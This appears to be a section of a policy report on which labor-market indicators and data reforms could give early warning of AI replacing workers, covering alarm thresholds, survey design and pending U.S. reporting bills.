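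National hours and employment reflect any effects of AI that all jobs share, but they also reflect ageing, immigration, interest rates and other influences. Comparing countries or firms that adopted AI at different times would capture some of the effects that comparing occupations misses. It would still miss any effect that reached late adopters through prices, wages or competition.

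## Which indicators should policymakers watch, and what data are missing?

No existing series passes all four tests for an early warning: timing, sensitivity, few false alarms and a traceable cause. This ranking is a judgment that gives most weight to timing, since a series that moves after unemployment can't warn anyone:

| Rank | Indicator | Early? | Sensitive? | Few false alarms? | Traceable to AI? |
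|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiring and job-finding rates of young workers | Yes, they have moved first so far | Only in payroll records | Partly, because hiring also slows when interest rates rise | Partly, by occupation |
| 2 | Unemployment insurance claims | For layoffs, not for slower hiring | Yes, they count every claim | Partly, because recessions and storms raise them | Partly, where states record occupations |
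| 3 | Output growing while hours fall | Partly, with quarterly figures | Partly | Partly, because recoveries look similar | No |
| 4 | Weekly hours in exposed industries | For hourly staff | For hourly staff | No | Partly, by industry |
| 5 | Movement from employment straight out of the labor force | Partly | Partly | Partly, because most leavers have other reasons | Partly, by last occupation |
| 6 | Participation by age and education | No | Not for narrow groups | No | No |
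| 7 | Involuntary part-time work | Partly | No | No | No |
| 8 | Time diaries | No | No | Partly | No |

Hiring of young workers is the first indicator to watch because it is the only candidate that already seems to have moved. Official data are too limited to track it closely. Each month the CPS reaches only about 900 workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed quarter of jobs. State wage records cover nearly all employees, but researchers wait four to six months for them, and the national version does not include occupations, according to Beech. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the payroll company ADP. Its data cover more than 25 million employees, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), but its clients may not represent all employers.

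The problem may also affect only a minority of young people. *Class of 2026* (Gould and Fast, 2026) reports that 85 percent of young college graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. That figure leaves out graduates without jobs, and an occupation can grow while taking on fewer beginners. Still, weak hiring in programming is not enough to conclude that graduates in general are in trouble.

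Unemployment claims rank second because they come out every week, although AI has not visibly affected them. They miss people whom firms never hired and many whom firms dismissed. Beech cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits.

Rising output combined with falling hours comes closest to the definition of labor substitution, but it does not show the cause. The average workweek in the employer survey would be a more useful indicator if more of the work exposed to AI were paid by the hour.

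The number of workers who leave the labor force straight from a job is more informative than the participation rate, because the CPS records which occupation they left. The participation rate also jumps when the population estimates change each January. Counts of involuntary part-time workers swing too much from month to month and miss cuts in long workweeks. Time diaries rank last because they are the slowest and least precise source.

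The number of online job advertisements can change without any change in hiring, which limits the value of these advertisements as a daily substitute for hiring data. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online listings were for jobs that the company never intended to fill, and that share could change.

### Substitution or recession?

A recession can move nearly all of these series, so the pattern across them matters more than any one:

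| | AI substitution | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Keeps growing | Falls |
| Hours | Fall mainly in exposed occupations | Fall widely, with factories early |
| Hiring of young workers | Falls mainly in exposed occupations | Falls in most occupations |
| Unemployment claims | Low at first, later higher among office workers | Rise quickly in many industries |
| Involuntary part-time work | Little change | Rises sharply |
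| When interest rates fall | Exposed occupations stay weak | Exposed occupations recover with the rest |

The most useful pair of indicators is output and hours worked. If both fall, employers are probably short of customers. If output grows while hours fall, they are producing more with less labor, and the next step is to check whether the lost hours are in occupations exposed to AI.

That check matters because the early part of a recovery looks much the same. In the second half of 2009, American output was growing again while employers were still cutting jobs. Building data centers also adds to national output, whether or not AI replaces any workers. Output and hours by industry would be a better guide than national totals.

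The two patterns can also overlap. A firm that has delayed replacing staff with AI may do it when a recession gives it a reason to cut costs. The figures would look like those of an ordinary recession at first, and the difference would appear only when employment stayed low after sales recovered.

In the third quarter of 2026, U.S. hours worked were rising slowly along with output, so the national figures matched neither column.

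### How an alarm rule works

A rule fixed in advance stops officials from explaining away bad figures or panicking over one odd month. The best-known example is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 so that the government could start sending money to households automatically at the beginning of a recession:

Sahm indicator = average unemployment rate over the last three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

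The rule signals a recession when the indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points. Suppose the lowest three-month average of the past year was 4.0 percent and the last three monthly rates are 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6 percent. Their average is 4.5 percent, which is 0.5 points above the low, so the threshold is met.

Averaging over three months makes the rule less sensitive to random swings, and comparing with the recent low lets it work whether unemployment is normally 4 percent or 6. The threshold is the size of rise that had accompanied past American recessions. The rule can still fail. It signaled a recession in July 2024, but none followed. Sahm and other economists pointed out that immigration had been adding job seekers, which can raise the unemployment rate even if nobody loses a job. With immigration now low, the rule is more likely to miss a real downturn.

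An alarm for AI replacing workers couldn't base its threshold on past episodes, because none have happened on a large scale. Its designers would have to start from how much the indicator varies by chance.

### An alarm for hours in exposed occupations

Suppose officials use the CPS to track the gap in average weekly hours between the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and the quarter least exposed. Every three months they compare the latest gap with its average in a base year. If the most exposed workers' hours have fallen relative to the least exposed workers' by more than a threshold, they treat it as a warning.

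Under the earlier assumptions about the CPS, the gap in a single month has a standard error of about 13 minutes. Averaging three months reduces the error less than it would if the samples were independent, because the monthly samples overlap. The base year also has some error, so a reasonable estimate for the standard error of the change is 12 minutes.

If nothing has really changed, a normally distributed error has a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding a threshold of 24 minutes, or two standard errors, and causing a false alarm in any one quarter. Over ten years of quarterly checks, officials should expect about one false alarm (40 × 0.023).

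Now suppose that AI starts to shorten exposed workers' weeks by two minutes more every month. The table gives the time until the alarm has an 80 percent chance of going off:

| Threshold | False alarms expected in ten years | Months until an alarm is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 6.3 | 12 |
| 18 minutes | 2.7 | 15 |
| 24 minutes | 0.9 | 18 |
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 21 |

Lowering the threshold from 24 minutes to 12 brings the warning forward by six months but produces about seven times as many false alarms. The six-month figure is based on a change of two minutes a month, but the time that workers say AI saves them rose by only about one minute a month between late 2024 and mid-2026. At that slower pace, the warning would come after about two years with the 12-minute threshold and three years with the 24-minute one.

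A Sahm-style comparison with the previous 12 months would work badly here. It suits recessions because they raise unemployment quickly, but a gap that widens by one minute a month would never be more than about 12 minutes wider than it was a year earlier, so the example uses a fixed base year. With a fixed base, though, an old trend also builds up. If exposed workers' hours had already been falling by 12 minutes a year relative to the others', as in one of the earlier examples, the trend alone would eventually set off any of these alarms. Officials would have to estimate the trend from data before the base year and subtract it.

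Requiring two indicators to agree reduces false alarms while missing fewer real changes than a higher threshold would. Suppose a second rule, based on young workers' job finding, has the same 6.7 percent chance of a false alarm in a quarter as the 18-minute rule for hours. If the errors were unrelated, both rules would give false alarms together in 0.067 × 0.067, or 0.45 percent, of quarters, which is less than once in 50 years. The errors are partly related, since interest rates affect both hours and job finding, so the benefit would be smaller.

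The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only leads to a special survey or a public review of the evidence, a few false alarms in a decade do little harm. The threshold should be higher if the alarm extends benefits for millions of people. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes the same dilemma between overreacting, which could waste resources, and preparing too little, which could leave workers without support.

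One proposal already ties longer unemployment benefits to a trigger, but the trigger is the unemployment rate. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would let benefits last 52 weeks, instead of the current standard of up to 26, once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Reaching that rate from the November 2026 level would take about 7.7 million more unemployed people. The trigger would help in a deep recession but do little for workers whom AI displaces gradually. Those who stop looking for work would also make it harder to reach, because they no longer count as unemployed.

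### Occupation and hours in wage records

Better data would let officials set lower thresholds without more false alarms. Almost every American employer already reports each worker's quarterly pay to its state for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation or hours. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes adding both.

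The records would give much more precise estimates than the CPS. If they cover about 150 million jobs in 500 occupations, the average occupation would have around 300,000 records, compared with about 90 people in a month of the CPS. Adding hours worked would also help. Beech notes that most sources on earnings don't include hours, so researchers can't tell a pay cut from a shorter week.

FAI acknowledges that the extra fields would burden employers, who would have to match their own job titles to official occupation codes. The federal government also has limited authority over state records, but it could require the new fields by law, pay states to modernize their systems, or publish a standard for them to adopt. In its draft budget for 2027, a House committee recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards.

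The proposal would also miss the self-employed, because wage records don't cover them. The records don't show who uses AI either, so researchers would still depend on exposure scores. And unless the rules specified how to report salaried workers' hours, employers might report a standard week for them, as they do in the CES.

Goldschlag (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. He would add occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from wage records and details such as workers' ages. He would also combine them with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database where employers report new workers soon after hiring them. This combination looks especially promising because it could show within months whether firms were hiring fewer 23-year-old programmers.

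### New questions in existing surveys

FAI also proposes that the CPS ask every month whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then compare the hours of users and non-users directly instead of guessing from occupations who uses AI. A longer yearly set of questions would ask how much time AI saves, whether it has replaced tasks that people used to do without it, and whether their team has grown or shrunk. FAI accepts that the sample would still be too small for many occupations and that the answers wouldn't prove what AI caused.

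The disagreement is sharper over the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which employers report their vacancies, hires and departures each month. Nine senators led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley suggested collecting the occupations and wages of people who join and leave. Goldschlag would add questions about AI to count hires and layoffs at firms that use it, as well as hires and layoffs that employers attribute to it.

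FAI advises against expanding JOLTS because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month, and a longer form could make more of them stop answering. That objection is strong against the senators' version, which would require firms to look up details of every person hired or dismissed. It is weaker against adding one or two short questions about AI, but answers to those would depend on an employer's opinion of why a job disappeared.

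A third approach is to link existing data. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI and also holds the records that link workers to employers, but Beech notes that it doesn't join the two. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center recommended linking firms' survey answers to their hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). This would add little work for employers and would show whether firms hire fewer young people after they adopt AI, although firms that adopt it may also differ in other ways.

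### Should employers have to report job losses due to AI?

Several lawmakers want employers to report the losses themselves. The U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Hawley and Warner introduced in the Senate, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report four numbers within 30 days of the end of each quarter:

- people laid off substantially because AI had taken over their work
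- people hired because of AI
- positions left empty because AI had taken over the work
- people in retraining because of AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end. The Labor Department would decide later which private companies to include.

The count of empty positions is the best part of the bill, because unemployment claims don't capture them. But it includes only positions that somebody held during the previous quarter, so a growing firm that would once have added ten junior analysts and now adds none has nothing to report.

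The main objection to asking employers whether AI caused layoffs is that they may not know or may not tell. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If a company lost customers, bought AI software and moved some work abroad in the same year, there may be no correct answer. In 2025, New York began asking employers to disclose whether AI was a reason for a mass layoff. A year later, no notice had cited AI, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

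Yet the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts for which employers cited AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Employers may find it easier to mention AI in an announcement to investors than on a form for the state. The firm's total is also small, at about 13,000 cuts a month, compared with the about 1.8 million Americans who move from a job into unemployment in a normal month.

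The Senate bill has been in committee since November 2025, and representatives introduced a House version in June 2026. Giella still described the legislation as a proposal in December 2026. These are the main federal plans for better data:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Require quarterly reports from employers | In Senate committee; House version introduced June 2026 |
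| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Add survey questions, a research hub and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Sponsors promoted it at a Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Let AI developers and users share workforce data voluntarily | Sent to a Senate committee in April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Improve federal data and require disclosure in some mass layoffs | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

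The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, contains the most useful idea for tracing displacement. It would create a trial data series on how workers move between occupations, covering at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. Officials could see whether former customer service agents were moving into better or worse jobs. But the bill authorizes no additional money for its research hub.

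States have moved faster. From July 2027, California will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and its employment agency will publish a summary every quarter. Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring annual reports on AI's effects from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. If each state defines an AI layoff differently, researchers won't be able to add up the results.

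### A time-use survey built for this purpose

None of these proposals would show that an analyst now finishes her work by two in the afternoon. A time diary could show this, but the ATUS would need different questions, a larger sample and faster publication. The safest option would be to keep the ATUS unchanged and run a separate survey of workers alongside it, because changing the ATUS could break a series that goes back to 2003.

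The most valuable change would be to ask what people do during the workday, which the ATUS mostly records only as "working". For each stretch of work, a new diary could ask what the main task was, whether AI did part of it, and whether the respondent was working, waiting for software to finish, or taking a break. The answers would also fill a gap in data on tasks. According to Beech, the O*NET database relies on an average of only 71 observations per occupation and updates its descriptions infrequently.

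Better survey questions can do more than a larger sample to reveal the idle time that AI creates. If respondents report only a third of that time, questions that got them to report all of it would triple the recorded change, which would then take only a ninth as many interviews to detect.

#### Diaries on the web

The Bureau of Labor Statistics and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, have been testing an online alternative to the telephone diary. NORC's *Evaluating a Web Mode for the American Time Use Survey* describes two trials. In 2022, 45 people completed both a web diary, with an interviewer watching, and a telephone diary. In 2023, 790 people filled in the web diary by themselves, and NORC then interviewed 60 of them about how they had understood it.

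Most people could fill in a time diary without an interviewer. Their diaries had a similar number of activities to telephone diaries from 2022, but the activities lasted longer and there were more gaps. People using a mobile phone listed fewer activities than those using a computer. Some respondents also left out activities or recorded the wrong ones.

These differences would matter a great deal for research on AI, because the survey has to record short breaks and people typing on a phone may be the least likely to list them. If the Bureau switched everyone to the web in one year, a change in recorded working time could come entirely from the new method. The Bureau would have to collect both kinds of diary for a year or more and measure the difference.

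#### Repeat interviews and quarterly results

The Bureau of Labor Statistics could run a new survey that asks people how they spent a day, then asks them again a year later, ideally about the same day of the week. It could then compare workers' days before and after they began using AI. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, also recommends following individual workers over the long term (ARI 2025).

Repeat interviews would reduce the error as well. If r is the correlation between a person's working time on the two days, then:

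variance of the change = 2 × variance of one year's average × (1 − r)

One person's days differ a lot, so r might be only 0.3. The variance would then fall by 30 percent, as much as if there were about 43 percent more interviews. But if a third of respondents refused the second interview, the loss of pairs would cancel the gain. The stronger reason for repeat interviews is that they can show which people changed their working time.

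If the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) published its quarterly figures a few months after each quarter instead of once a year, the longest delay between collecting and publishing data would fall by about a year. But each quarter has only a quarter of the annual sample, so its standard errors are twice as large as the annual ones. Quarterly figures would be useful mainly for large groups, unless the survey interviewed many more people.

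### What a larger sample would cost

The ATUS cost about $6 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Census Bureau's work accounted for roughly two-thirds of it. If the Census Bureau's $4 million grows with the number of interviews and the other $2 million stays fixed:

yearly cost = $2 million + number of interviews × cost per interview

Dividing $4 million by the 8,520 interviews that the Bureau planned gives about $470 each. Dividing it by the 6,100 that it completed in 2025 gives about $660. The fiscal year doesn't match the calendar year, so these figures are rough. The table uses both:

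| Interviews a year | Smallest detectable yearly change, all workers | Smallest detectable yearly change, a quarter of workers | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,100 | 2.2 hours a week | 4.4 hours a week | $5–6 million |
| 12,200 | 1.6 hours | 3.1 hours | $8–10 million |
| 24,400 | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | $13–18 million |
| 61,000 | 0.7 hours | 1.4 hours | $31–42 million |
| 122,000 | 0.5 hours | 1.0 hours | $59–83 million |

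Workers say AI saves them 51 minutes a week. Detecting a one-year fall in hours of that size would take roughly 41,000 interviews and cost between $21 million and $29 million a year. Interviewing only people with jobs would cost less, since about 40 percent of ATUS diaries come from people without one. Web diaries would probably be cheaper than telephone calls, but the tests did not include cost figures.

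The ATUS is limited by its sample as well as its budget, because it draws on households that have finished the CPS. If 64 percent of the 7,500 households due to finish each month respond, about 4,800 are available, and the ATUS already contacts 2,050 of them. Contacting them all would produce only about 14,000 interviews a year at the 2025 pace. To get more, the survey would have to interview several people per household or find its sample elsewhere.

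Paying respondents could bring in more interviews from the existing sample. In a 2001 trial, a $20 payment raised the response rate from 69 to 77 percent, and $40 raised it to 83 percent. The Bureau decided that paying everyone would cost too much and now sends $10 in cash only to people who are hard to reach, such as those aged 15 to 24. Sending $20 to all 24,600 people selected each year would cost about $490,000, or 8 percent of the budget. If the payment worked as well as it did in 2001, it would produce about 12 percent more interviews. But $20 buys much less now, and response rates have fallen so far that the old result may no longer hold.

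The Bureau currently plans to continue the survey without changes until October 2028. If a new survey began in January 2029 and published its results quarterly, the first year-over-year comparison would be available around mid-2030. Adding AI questions to the CPS or occupations to wage records would also take time, but both could build on data the government already collects from far more people.
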